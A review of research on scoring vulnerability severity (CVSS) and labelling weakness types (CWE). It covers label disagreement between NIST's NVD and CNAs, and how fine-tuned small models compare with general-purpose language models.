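In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work, with an average of 6.5 years of CVSS experience, to score four flaws each from a set of eight. The study concentrated on three metrics that experts had described as difficult.

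| Flaw | Metric | Most common answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required, 76% | None, 24% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required, 58% | None, 42% |
| Malicious web page opened in Chrome | Attack Vector | Network, about 70% | Local, about 30% |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local, about 60% | Network, about 40% |
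| Interception of network traffic | Attack Vector | Network, about 60% | Adjacent, nearly 30% |
| Five of the eight flaws | Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | Changed, about 40% |

In stored cross-site scripting, the attacker's code sits on a web page and runs in the browser of anyone who visits. Participants disagreed on whether the visit counts as user interaction. The official CVSS examples count it, but about 30% of the participants had never read the documentation. The choice can change the severity tier. If such a flaw needs no privileges, has changed scope and has a low impact on confidentiality and integrity, it scores 6.1 (Medium) when the visit counts and 7.2 (High) when it doesn't.

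Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated before, mixed with two new ones. 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity tier than before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 (57%) stayed in the same tier, 27 moved up and 24 moved down. Two of the repeated flaws were minor weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities, such as a server that reveals its software version. Leaving those two out hardly changes the result, with 34 of 59 ratings (58%) staying in the same tier.

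Models could score higher than these percentages, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and their participants worked from short descriptions, whereas NIST's analysts can also read the references. But the NVD usually publishes only one vector per flaw, and for flaws like these another analyst could easily have chosen a different one.

Label reliability also affects claims that models beat experts. In *Analysing and Scoring Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reports Using Deep Learning*, Zijing Zhang (2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.128 for a model that predicts severity, compared with 0.537 for human experts. If both were measured against the published scores, as is usual, the model may simply have learned the NVD's scoring habits better than the experts had.

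### NIST and the CNAs

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared NVD and CNA scores up to January 2025. Both had scored about 44,000 records, and their scores differed on about 61% of them. Another 28,000 records had only a CNA score. Even if the NVD had given every one of those the same score as the CNA, the scores would still differ on 37% of the combined total of roughly 72,000 records.

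The NVD and the CNA chose the same vector on at most 39% of the records that both scored. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 matched the NVD's vector on 48.8% of the 2024 records. The two sets of records differ, but a small model trained on the NVD's vectors and given only the description seems to match the NVD more often than the CNAs do.

The disagreement is very uneven:

| CNA or publisher | Records also scored by the NVD | Most disputed metric | Share in dispute |
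|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB (vulnerability database) | 4,742 | Confidentiality | 82% |
| Samsung Mobile | 872 | Privileges Required | 52% |
| Intel | 540 | Attack Complexity | 50% |
| Wordfence (WordPress security) | 2,132 | User Interaction | 45% |
| GitHub | 5,441 | Availability | 24% |
| CISA's enrichment project | 4,860 | Privileges Required | 11% |
| Oracle | 335 | Attack Complexity | under 1% |

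The Wordfence dispute is probably the same one that divided the survey participants, since cross-site scripting is common in WordPress plugins.

Zhang and colleagues discussed the causes with the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts. Some differences are mistakes, but others are legitimate. For example, a Linux distributor may score a flaw lower than the original developers would because it turns on a protection by default. Vendors also know things about their products that NIST's analysts can't look up. The NVD's analysts said they may have to assume the worst case when a description leaves out a detail. A model trained on such labels also learns to assume the worst when a description is vague, which may be one reason it predicts Critical too often.

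Experts can disagree widely, as they did on CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in the container software runC. The NVD, three Linux distributors and two analysts who had carried out the attack produced four different vectors. The analysts set Privileges Required to High because the attack needs administrator rights inside the container. Among the NVD and the distributors, three chose None and one chose Low. The CVSS formula gives these vectors scores from 7.5 to 8.6, so here they all fall in the High severity tier.

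Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors tend to score higher than the NVD and security researchers lower, but their regression supports a weaker claim. Where a CNA's score differs from the NVD's, the CNA's score minus the NVD's is 1.2 points higher for vendors than for other CNAs. The regression's baseline is 1.5 points below the NVD, so the typical vendor could still score slightly lower than the NVD. An earlier study of ten CNAs, which Zhang and colleagues criticise as too narrow, found that the NVD generally scored higher than the CNAs.

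### Identical text, different vectors

A model that always gives its most probable answer predicts the same vector for two identical descriptions, so if their reference vectors differ, at least one prediction will count as wrong.

Microsoft reuses many standard descriptions across its records. Zhang and colleagues found 291 groups of Microsoft records with identical text. Microsoft assigned different vectors to records in the same group in 207 of these groups, and the NVD did so in 160. Some of these records differ in weakness type or product, which can justify different scores. In the 159 groups where weakness type and product also matched, Microsoft's vectors still differed in 75 (47%) and the NVD's in 62 (39%).

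Central scoring by the NVD is not always more consistent than a vendor's own scoring. Among 138 groups of identically worded Cisco records, the NVD's CVSS vectors differed within 61 groups, while Cisco's differed within only 8. Most of that gap may come from details in Cisco's advisories that the descriptions leave out. Among the 41 groups that also matched on weakness type and product, the NVD's vectors differed in 9 and Cisco's in 4.

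### Relabelling the NVD with a language model

Weakness types can be checked in a similar way, by having a second labeller classify the same records. Mosievskiy used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to relabel 318,979 descriptions for about $395. Its labels matched the NVD's exactly for 73.1% of them, or 84.5% when parent and child types also counted as matches. These figures don't show which label is right when the two differ.

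He then reviewed 100 random disagreements by hand:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sonnet's label clearly more accurate | 72 |
| Both acceptable | 16 |
| Unclear, or both too general | 9 |
| NVD's label clearly more accurate | 3 |

If the same proportions hold for all disagreements, Sonnet's label is better than the NVD's for about 19% of records (0.269 × 0.72). This estimate is weaker than it looks because Mosievskiy was the only reviewer and is not a CWE specialist. Reading Sonnet's reasoning before deciding, without a matching explanation from NIST, could also have swayed him. He reviewed only records where the two labels differed, so he would have missed any that both had labelled wrongly.

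Because Sonnet's labels helped to train his classifier and select its test records, his test partly measures how well the classifier imitates Sonnet.

A larger problem is that the review relied on descriptions, which can leave out the root cause. For CVE-2024-0149, the flaw in NVIDIA's driver, a reviewer with only the text would probably prefer the fine-tuned Phi-3.5's answer, exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), to the NVD's out-of-bounds read (CWE-125). But MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, tells labellers to name the root cause and not the consequence. If the driver does read past the end of a buffer, the NVD's label is right, and the model's answer is the best guess possible from the text.

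The correct label is less clear for CVE-2024-0204, the login bypass in GoAnywhere MFT. The NVD's label, CWE-425, is more informative because it covers how the bypass works. Dixit and colleagues consider the model's answer, improper authentication (CWE-287), more intuitive, but exact-match scoring marks it wrong.

### Checking labels against the code

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, went beyond the description. Their system, CWEAgent, uses language models to read the advisory, the fix and the surrounding code, then looks for the CWE definition that fits best. It doesn't train on the NVD's labels, so it can't simply repeat them. A second component judges whether a different NVD label is still defensible. They ran it on 15,556 open-source flaws from 2017 to 2026:

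| NVD label compared with the evidence | Share |
|---|---|
| Same type as CWEAgent's | 49.7% |
| Overlapping type, often broader or narrower | 25.0% |
| Defensible from another point of view | 6.4% |
| Contradicted or unsupported | 3.6% |
| Remaining cases, probably CWEAgent's own errors | 15.3% |

Manual review confirmed that 434 of the 564 labels in the "contradicted or unsupported" group were wrong, which is 2.8% of all labels. The true share of wrong labels could be higher because the review didn't cover labels that CWEAgent had accepted. In a separate test, CWEAgent chose the right type for 85 of 100 flaws, so the 49.7% figure is approximate.

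One of the errors is the reverse of the NVIDIA case. In CVE-2026-26014, encryption software can use the same "nonce" twice with one key, when a nonce should be used only once per key. An attacker can then recover an authentication key and forge messages. The NVD chose CWE-200, which describes the exposed key, but the root cause is CWE-323, reuse of a nonce, which even the description mentions.

The 3.6% and Mosievskiy's 19% are compatible because he counted a label as worse even if it was only too general, while Nong and colleagues treat most such labels as defensible. So imprecise labels are common, but clearly false ones are fairly rare, at least in open-source software.

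False labels rose from roughly 1–3% of the total in 2017–2018 to 3–6% in 2021–2026. They are at least as common among Critical flaws as among Medium ones. The CNA that assigned the identifier is the best available clue to a label's quality. Simple corrections wouldn't help much, because the 434 confirmed errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right types.

CWEAgent matches the NVD's weakness type 49.7% of the time, compared with 70.9% for Phi-3.5, even though only CWEAgent reads the code. The two were tested on different records, and CWEAgent's were memory errors in open-source software, which are hard to label. Phi-3.5 had also learned from about 40,000 examples which type the NVD tends to choose for a given phrase.

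### How label errors limit measured accuracy

If 100 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a model that classifies every record correctly will score 90%, because its answers won't match those 100 labels.

For an imperfect model, label errors can hide correct answers or reward wrong ones. Take a measured accuracy of 70.9%, which is 709 matches in 1,000. The number of truly correct answers depends on what the model does with the 100 mislabelled records:

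| Answers on the 100 mislabelled records | Matches with the reference | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 709 | 809 |
| Right as often as on the other 900, never repeating the wrong label | 709 | 788 |
| Always the same wrong label as the reference | 709 | 609 |

The last row is an extreme case, but models tend towards it when the same labellers supplied the training data. A model that has learned to answer CWE-200 whenever a description mentions exposed data will give the same wrong answer as the NVD for CVE-2026-26014. At the 3.6% error rate from the code audit, the possible range narrows to 67.3–74.5%.

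This calculation is harder to apply to severity because it assumes that each record has one correct label, and even experts disagree about the correct label for some metrics.

### Fewer labels from one central team

Since NIST stopped routinely rescoring records in April 2026, a growing share of the available scores must come from CNAs and CISA. New training sets will therefore contain more of the vendors' own judgements. This is expected to affect models trained since then, but the regression by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show whether predicted scores would rise or fall.

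Zhang and colleagues used older data to measure how much accuracy falls when the labeller changes. They rebuilt CVSS-BERT, removed test descriptions that also appeared in the training data, and tested the model on each CNA's records separately. On Wordfence records, its accuracy for User Interaction was about 40% lower than in the original study. On VulDB records, the drops were similarly large for Privileges Required and the impact metrics. Newer products and phrasing may explain part of this, but the drops occurred in the metrics on which these two CNAs differ most from the NVD.

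A training set that mixes records from many CNAs would contain all of these conventions. A model could learn them separately if its input included the CNA's name, but descriptions often omit it. Without the name, the model can only learn whichever convention is most common for a given wording.

The data can also look more reliable than they are when NIST scores fewer records for the NVD. Zhang and colleagues report that before 2025, 48% of CNAs differed from the NVD by at least one metric on their typical record, compared with 16% from February 2025 to March 2026. They suggest that better descriptions may explain the drop, and very short descriptions did become much rarer. But their comparison counts a record as agreement whenever the NVD has no score for it. If NIST scores fewer records, measured agreement rises even if nobody's scoring has changed.

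### Machine-made labels in later training sets

Mosievskiy's classifier has already learned from machine-made labels, including labels for 30,100 records that had none in the NVD. It picked up Sonnet's tendency to assign narrow types, an effect that was intended and has been measured.

Model-generated labels could also enter the training data by a less controlled route, though this is still only a concern. A CNA could publish a model's suggestion as its own label without checking it, and the next model would then learn from it as if a person had made the decision. Anyone building a training set can filter out CIRCL's bulk labels by their machine-generated tag, but a suggestion that a CNA has adopted may have no such tag. The same problem could arise in the NVD under NIST's planned AI workflow.

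Unchecked labels generated by models would distort tests as well as training. Suppose a model is right on 70% of records, but 20% of the test labels are copies of its own predictions. It would match all of those copies and 70% of the other labels, so its measured accuracy would be 76% instead of 70%. It is unknown how many published labels come from models or how much they already affect test results.

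The blog post *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine* rejects any use of AI in vulnerability databases for now. Its main complaint is that companies' automated posts cite invented CVE identifiers and that nobody at those companies responds to corrections. The examples are generated news posts on social media, so they don't show how often a classifier chooses the wrong severity or weakness type. An encoder with a fixed list of labels can't invent an identifier, but uncorrected errors are a problem for classifiers too, since a wrong label that nobody fixes can end up in the next training set.

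Nong and colleagues propose a middle position, in which a model suggests weakness types and flags suspicious ones, and a person makes the final decision. This keeps a human check only if the reviewer looks at the evidence instead of just approving the model's suggestion.

### CISA's framework for data quality

On 22 September 2026 CISA published a plan for the "Quality Era" of the CVE programme. The plan divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two proposed measures for content: the share of records that meet defined quality criteria, and how often records need correction after publication. CISA set no targets or deadlines for either.

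Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that some security experts were sceptical of the plan. They objected that it doesn't address software identifiers and that CISA had not released baseline figures. Without a baseline, it will be hard to tell whether quality has improved.

Neither measure would necessarily reveal the disagreements described here. Another analyst might reject a record's labels even if it has a complete vector and a specific weakness type. A low correction rate could mean the labels are good or that nobody has checked them. A more direct test would be to have a second team label a random sample of records without seeing the first team's labels, then publish how often the two teams agree.

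CISA also wants more organisations to add labels to existing records, as its own Vulnrichment project does. That could restore some of the second opinions that NIST no longer provides. It would also add scoring conventions, so anyone who trains a model on the labels would need to track who assigned each one.

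## Do large general-purpose models do better than small fine-tuned ones?

In published tests, small fine-tuned models match or beat much larger general-purpose models at predicting CVSS metrics, as long as they have enough labelled records to learn from. The general-purpose models tested date from 2024 to early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger ones, which may do better.

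A comparison between GPT-5 and the fine-tuned Phi-3.5, for example, tests several differences at once. GPT-5 is far larger, but only Phi-3.5 was trained specifically on the NVD's labels. The prompts may also differ in whether they include solved examples, scoring rules, an advisory or source code. The most useful tests change only one of these factors at a time.

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

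Dixit and colleagues ran Phi-3.5 on 2,000 of the 2024 records before and after fine-tuning. The untuned model's prompt listed the fields and their allowed values but gave no examples or scoring rules.

| | Untuned, tier as written | Untuned, tier from vector | Fine-tuned | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier accuracy | 20.8% | 43.5% | 69.6% | 65.3% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.58 | 2.08 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
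| Exact vectors | 2.4% | 2.4% | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| Correct weakness types | 25.7% | 25.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

The untuned model's outputs are often inconsistent with each other. Only 3.4% of its written scores match its vector, and only 37.0% of its written tiers match its score. It labels 62.4% of the records Critical, although its vectors would put only 3.4% in that tier and the NVD puts 13.3% there. It labels only nine records Medium.

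Calculating the tier from the vector doubles the accuracy to 43.5% at no extra cost, but always answering "Medium" would be right for 47.5% of this sample. It also increases the average score error. For 213 records, the vector doesn't lead to any of the four tiers, probably because it usually sets all three impacts to None, which makes the score 0.

Phi-3.5 has only 3.8 billion parameters, so this test shows what fine-tuning adds but not how a large untuned model would do. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. It used about 1,700 labelled records for training and 431 for testing.

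| How GPT-4o used the labelled records | Average accuracy over the eight metrics |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 77.0% |
| 24 similar examples in each prompt | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.3% |

ModernBERT, a fine-tuned encoder with 150 million parameters, scored 92.1% on the same records. The labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 15 points, but it had no clear lead over the much smaller ModernBERT, which was fine-tuned on the same labels.

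### What examples and rules add

Examples in the prompt can replace much of the fine-tuning. In a larger test by Sanvito and colleagues, with more than 27,000 records, adding 24 examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 75.7% to 91.5%. For each new description, a search program chose the training records closest in meaning as the examples.

Part of this gain may come from near-duplicates, because the test used a random split. For one of the Wireshark crashes, the search could have found an almost identical record and put its label in the prompt. Fine-tuned models benefit from the same leak, so it affects the scores more than the ranking. GPT-4o reached 90.9% on 875 records scored after its training data ended, so it can't have memorised those scores in pretraining, but the prompt could still contain near-duplicates.

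Giving a model the same examples in every prompt helps less. In *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025) did this with three well-known vulnerabilities and saw no clear improvement.

Adding official definitions to the prompt doesn't necessarily help either. When Sanvito and colleagues added the CVSS specification's explanations to a prompt without examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.0%, and that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 80.4% to 76.7%.

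Rules written as questions worked better in *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction* (Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues, 2025). One question is whether someone can carry out the attack remotely. If so, Attack Vector is Network. If not, the next question is whether the attack needs local or physical access. With these rules, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59% to over 82%, and DeepSeek's rose from 48% to 78%.

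Pan and colleagues give an example of why a capable model may need such help. In stored cross-site scripting, CVSS treats the web server with the flaw and the visitor's browser as separate components, so Scope is Changed. Without examples, the best of three general models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3) got this right for only 11 of 72 such flaws. In one case, the model's answer identified the attack but treated both components as part of the same application.

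With similar examples in the prompt, the general models got up to 59 of the 72 right, while an older model trained on CVSS labels got all 72. The general models lacked the scoring convention, which is also unfamiliar to many people.

### Six general models on 31,000 records

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on more than 31,000 records from 2019 to 2024. Each prompt contained two examples, which had worked better than zero, five or ten in a trial on 6,000 records. The table compares four of the models with a program that always gives the most common value.

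| Metric | Most common value | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 80.2% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 87.9% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
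| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 69.5% | 55.7% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 66.1% | 61.8% | 51.1% |
| Average | 57.4% | 79.0% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 65.8% |

The other two models, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged about 72.6% and 66.4%. GPT-5 did best on every metric except Attack Vector, but on Attack Complexity it scored less than a point higher than a baseline that always gives the same answer.

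The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 gets 87.9% of metric values right on the 2024 records, but its task was easier. Always giving the most common value would average 62.4% on those records, five points more than on the records Jafarikhah and colleagues used to test GPT-5. Phi-3.5 was also trained and tested on the NVD's labels, while Jafarikhah and colleagues used the scores in the CVE List, which typically come from many CNAs with their own conventions. Compared with always giving the most common value on the same records, GPT-5 gains 21.6 points and Phi-3.5 gains 25.5.

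Memorisation also complicates the comparison, because many of these records and their scores were public before the models finished training. In a side test with 1,000 records, adding the CVE identifier raised accuracy sharply because the models could recall the published vector. Jafarikhah and colleagues therefore left identifiers out of the main test, but a model might still recognise some descriptions. Adding the weakness type or product names made little difference.

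The models also made many of the same mistakes. All six got Availability wrong for 28.7% of the records. GPT-5 was wrong on 32%, so all six models shared almost nine in ten of its mistakes on that metric. These overlap figures may be rough, though, because the paper reports that all six got Attack Complexity wrong for 17.9% of the records, which is impossible if GPT-5 was wrong on only 15.3%.

Combining models helps little because they make many of the same mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained classifiers to choose the final value of each metric from the six models' answers. On held-out records, the best combinations averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. The largest gain was 3.1 points, on Scope. An average gain of about one point hardly justifies running six models on every record, and a team that already has labels could use them to train a small model directly.

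### How many labels does a small model need?

Sanvito and colleagues also varied the number of labelled records. The fine-tuned encoders learned from these records, while the general models could only look up examples among them. The table shows the accuracy of the severity tier calculated from the predicted metrics.

| Model | About 22,000 labelled records | About 1,700 labelled records |
|---|---|---|
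| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 79.2% | 79.1% |
| CVEDrill (based on SecureBERT), fine-tuned | 79.2% | 69.1% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 71.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o with 24 examples | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with 24 examples | 75.9% | 78.4% |

With many labels, the two best encoders beat both general models. With few labels, ModernBERT, GPT-4o and Llama were too close to rank, because the margin of error with 431 test records is about four points. The random split probably makes all these scores higher than the models would reach on later records.

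The choice of encoder mattered most when there were few labeled examples. CVEDrill lost ten points with the smaller training set, even though its encoder had extra pretraining on security texts. The newer ModernBERT lost almost nothing.

Sanvito and colleagues then combined the approaches by taking the best model for each metric. Average metric accuracy rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%, and the average score error increased from 0.63 to 0.68 points. They chose the best models using the same records they tested on, which inflates the combination's results.

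General models have a clear advantage when there are no labels to train on. Version 4.0 of CVSS changed the metrics, and few records had scores in the new format when the study began. Sanvito and colleagues could test on only 38 example records published by FIRST, which were too few to fine-tune a model. With detailed definitions in the prompt, o3-mini got 78.0% of the metric values right, compared with 56.0% for always choosing the most severe value. With so few records, the result is only a rough guide, but it shows how a team could get initial labels after a change in the standard.

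### Which metrics suit which approach?

Marchiori and colleagues compared seven general models with classifiers trained on about 36,000 records. Most of the general models were small, and anyone can download all of them except GPT-4o mini. For the classifiers, a fixed encoder turned each description into numbers, and a separate program, XGBoost, learned to predict the metrics from them, so these weren't fine-tuned language models. The table shows the best system of each kind.

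| Metric | Gemma 3 (Google), untuned | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 95% | 89% |
| Attack Complexity | 92% | 87% |
| User Interaction | 95% | 87% |
| Privileges Required | 48% | 73% |
| Scope | 82% | 86% |
| Confidentiality | 62% | 77% |
| Integrity | 70% | 77% |
| Availability | 47% | 77% |

Gemma 3 did better on the first three metrics, which often follow from how the description presents the attack. The trained classifier did better on the other five, which depend more on scoring habits. Using the better system for each metric would give an average of 83.5%, compared with 73.8% for Gemma 3 alone and 81.1% for the classifier alone.

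However, Gemma 3 was tested on the 1,000 newest records, from March 2025 onwards, while the classifier was tested on a random fifth of records going back to 2002. The 83.5% therefore combines results from two different tests, and nobody ran the combined system on one set of records.

Some of the high scores may also come from models giving mostly the same value whatever the description. That would make similar scores likely, and four of the seven general models scored exactly 92% on Attack Complexity, while six scored between 46% and 48% on Privileges Required.

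GPT-5 scored 71.6% on Privileges Required in the test by Jafarikhah and colleagues, so not all general models are weak on it. The split in the table is most relevant to small, untuned models from early 2025.

### Results for models from 2026

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on CTI-Bench, including two commercial ones from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. CTI-Bench has 1,000 records each for severity scores and weakness types. Five of the results were:

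| Model | Mean absolute error in CVSS score | Correct weakness types |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.81 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.93 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 74.2% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, for security tasks | 1.39 | 69.4% |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B, for security tasks | 1.42 | 75.7% |

RedSage matches the two commercial models at identifying weakness types, and so does Mosievskiy's much smaller RoBERTa, with 75.6%. But RedSage's severity scores are much less accurate. It was trained on security tasks in general, which evidently doesn't replace training on CVSS labels.

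Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not fine-tuned for CVSS, predicted scores with an average error of 0.81 points, close to the fine-tuned Phi-3.5's 0.85. The two models were tested on different records, and Sonnet may have been pretrained on some of the benchmark's public answers. This is still the best published evidence that a strong general model can predict severity about as well as a small fine-tuned one. Newer models may do better, but none of the studies here tested them.

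### Giving the model more to read

A large model should be better able to use an advisory or source code, because it can handle long and varied text. Pan and colleagues tested this on GitHub bug reports, which often contain code and screenshots.

| System | F1 score for the severity tier |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with examples | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with examples | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with examples | 0.572 |
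| Llama 3.3 70B with richer examples and extra context | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra context, fine-tuned to answer directly | 0.566 |
| The same 8B model, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning first | 0.617 |
| The same 8B model, with reinforcement learning as well | 0.672 |

Extra context (project facts and summaries of code and screenshots) and richer examples together made little difference to the untuned 70B model's score. With the same context, the best 8B model scored 0.088 higher than the 70B model, despite being about a ninth of the size.

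The fine-tuned version that answered directly did slightly worse than the 70B model, so fine-tuning alone was not enough. The best version first learned from written explanations of the correct labels. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it produced several answers to each question and was rewarded for those closest to the NVD's value.

More text can also mislead. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of bug bounty reports, describes general models' CVSS errors as directional, so they don't simply cancel out.

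A model that reads the code may produce better labels that agree less with the NVD's. CWEAgent, the code-reading system by Nong and colleagues, matched the NVD's exact weakness type for only about half of the flaws in their main study. A test that treats the NVD's labels as correct could therefore rank such an agent below a small text-only model that has learned how the NVD assigns labels.

An agent system can also use a small fine-tuned model for scoring. *AgenticVM* (2026) describes a system of software agents for managing vulnerabilities. A fine-tuned BERT model predicts the eight CVSS metrics, and a separate agent uses fixed rules to check whether the affected software is present.

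### Cost, speed and repeatability

Small models are fast enough to label every new record. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 takes about half a second per record on a laptop-class chip, so it could label all 17,223 records from November 2026 in about 2.3 hours. The word-count baseline is much faster.

Small hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, are cheap too. In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues sent 124,416 queries to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models answered SSVC questions instead of predicting CVSS metrics, and their inputs could include advisories as well as the description. The calculated cost was $275.22, or about 0.22 cents per query. The real cost was probably lower, because the calculation charges every token the sum of the input and output prices.

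At that rate, one query for each of November's records would cost about $38. The larger models that Al Haddad and colleagues ruled out as too expensive would have cost roughly $260 to $3,800, calculated the same way at the prices of the time. Many organisations could afford that, but the cost rises with input length and the number of repeats.

Systems that gather more context are slower. Pan and colleagues' system takes about 26 seconds per report to summarise the code, project facts and screenshots and then predict the metrics. The hosted parts of this process cost about 0.2 cents per report. Finding similar past flaws to show an analyst adds 85 seconds and 3 cents but doesn't change the prediction.

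Running a model locally matters most for flaws that aren't public yet. An internal report of an unfixed flaw may be confidential, and a local model can label it without sending the text to another company.

Results from local models are also easier to reproduce, because a team can keep the exact model file and settings and rerun the same records a year later. The provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw a version. Berriche and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version and the time of each run, and keeping the raw answers.

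A model's settings can affect its answers as much as the choice of model. In a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, Berriche and colleagues changed only how one model chose its next token, and 274 of its 500 answers switched between right and wrong.

The program that reads the answers can have an even larger effect on the score. With CTI-Bench's original settings, Gemma 4 produced two readable weakness types for 1,000 records. The program ignored the unreadable answers and both readable ones were correct, so it reported an accuracy of 100%. Counting every record gives 0.2%. After Berriche and colleagues corrected the prompt, the settings and how answers were read, the same model scored 70.9%.

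An encoder with a fixed list of labels avoids unreadable answers, but it can still change over time. CIRCL retrains VLAI every day, so a team that wants to reproduce an old label has to record the model version there too.

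## What happens when the description is early, slanted or false?

Nearly all published tests use finished CVE descriptions. Before one is published, someone has usually confirmed the flaw and summarized it in a few standard phrases that fine-tuned models depend on. A rough bug report often lacks those phrases, and a text-only model can't check whether the report's author has played down the damage or invented the flaw.

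### Bug reports from before the CVE record

Many flaws first appear in public as ordinary bug reports, where people might describe a crash, post a log or ask whether an attacker could cause it. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on NVD descriptions can score such reports. They matched 5,581 CVE records from 2002 to 2025 with earlier texts from GitHub, the bug bounty platform HackerOne, the bug tracker Bugzilla and the oss-security mailing list.

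Public threads often gain a CVE identifier or a score later, which would reveal the answer, so Ma and colleagues removed identifiers, scoring terms, mentions of official patches and anything posted after the NVD entry. They then checked 200 texts by hand and estimated the remaining leakage at less than 2%.

A small BERT encoder trained on NVD descriptions had a mean absolute error of 0.89 points when tested on NVD descriptions. Without retraining, its error on the early reports was 1.31 points, 47% higher. The two figures come from different sets of vulnerabilities, so the difference in writing may not explain the whole increase.

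The early report on CVE-2023-27537, a flaw in the data transfer library libcurl, discusses what might happen when several threads share the same data, and its author is unsure whether anyone could exploit the problem. The NVD description gives only the affected versions and the missing lock between threads.

### Screening the text and splitting the metrics

The system that Ma and colleagues built for early reports works in four steps:

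1. **Discard ordinary bugs.** GPT-4o-mini decides whether an attacker could plausibly use the reported problem to breach security. Its instructions favour keeping doubtful cases.
2. **Remove irrelevant sentences.** A fine-tuned encoder, DistilBERT, labels each sentence as a trigger, a consequence or "other". The program deletes a sentence only if the encoder is more than 90% confident that it is "other".
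3. **Split the metrics.** GPT-4o-mini predicts Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and User Interaction, and cites the sentences it relied on. Four small BERT classifiers predict Scope and the three impact metrics.
4. **Calculate the score.** A program joins the eight values into a vector and applies the CVSS formula.

The metrics are split because attack conditions are often spread over several sentences, while a single word such as "crash" can reveal the damage. Ma and colleagues decided which group each metric belonged to by comparing the sentences in the reports with the metric's official definition. The published formula is puzzling because it gives a metric a higher value for "explicit" evidence when the sentences are less similar to its definition.

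The test of the first step used 46,940 issue reports from five open-source projects, of which 1,181 described vulnerabilities. GPT-4o-mini found essentially all of the 1,181, with 98% precision. In a separate test, the sentence filter kept 99.3% of the relevant sentences, but about 30% of the sentences it kept were irrelevant.

The full system had an error of 0.72 points on 851 held-out reports:

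| System | Mean absolute error on early reports |
|---|---|
| Small BERT trained on NVD descriptions | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini for all metrics, after screening | 1.04 |
| Full system without sentence screening | 0.96 |
| Small BERT trained on early reports | 0.88 |
| Medium BERT trained on early reports | 0.81 |
| Full system | 0.72 |

About three quarters of the improvement over the NVD-trained model comes from training the same kind of small BERT on early reports, so a team with a collection of matched reports could get most of the benefit without the rest of the system. The full system did worse on finished NVD descriptions (0.86) than on early reports, so it isn't better on every type of text.

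Sentence screening has a large effect even though it removed less than a fifth of the sentences in the validation reports. One likely reason is that the BERT classifiers accept at most 256 tokens, so deleting a long log leaves room for the sentences that matter. The classifiers were also trained on screened text, which puts them at a disadvantage on raw text.

### What still needs repeating

The benefit of splitting the metrics is the least certain part of the result. In a separate comparison, the small BERT classifiers were more accurate than GPT-4o-mini on all eight metrics, including the four that the system assigns to GPT-4o-mini. On Attack Vector, BERT's accuracy was 90.5% and GPT-4o-mini's was 80.6%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but justify the split because it lowers the error in the final score. Mistakes in different metrics can cancel out in the formula, so the two findings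 could both be true, but the study doesn't show that this happened.

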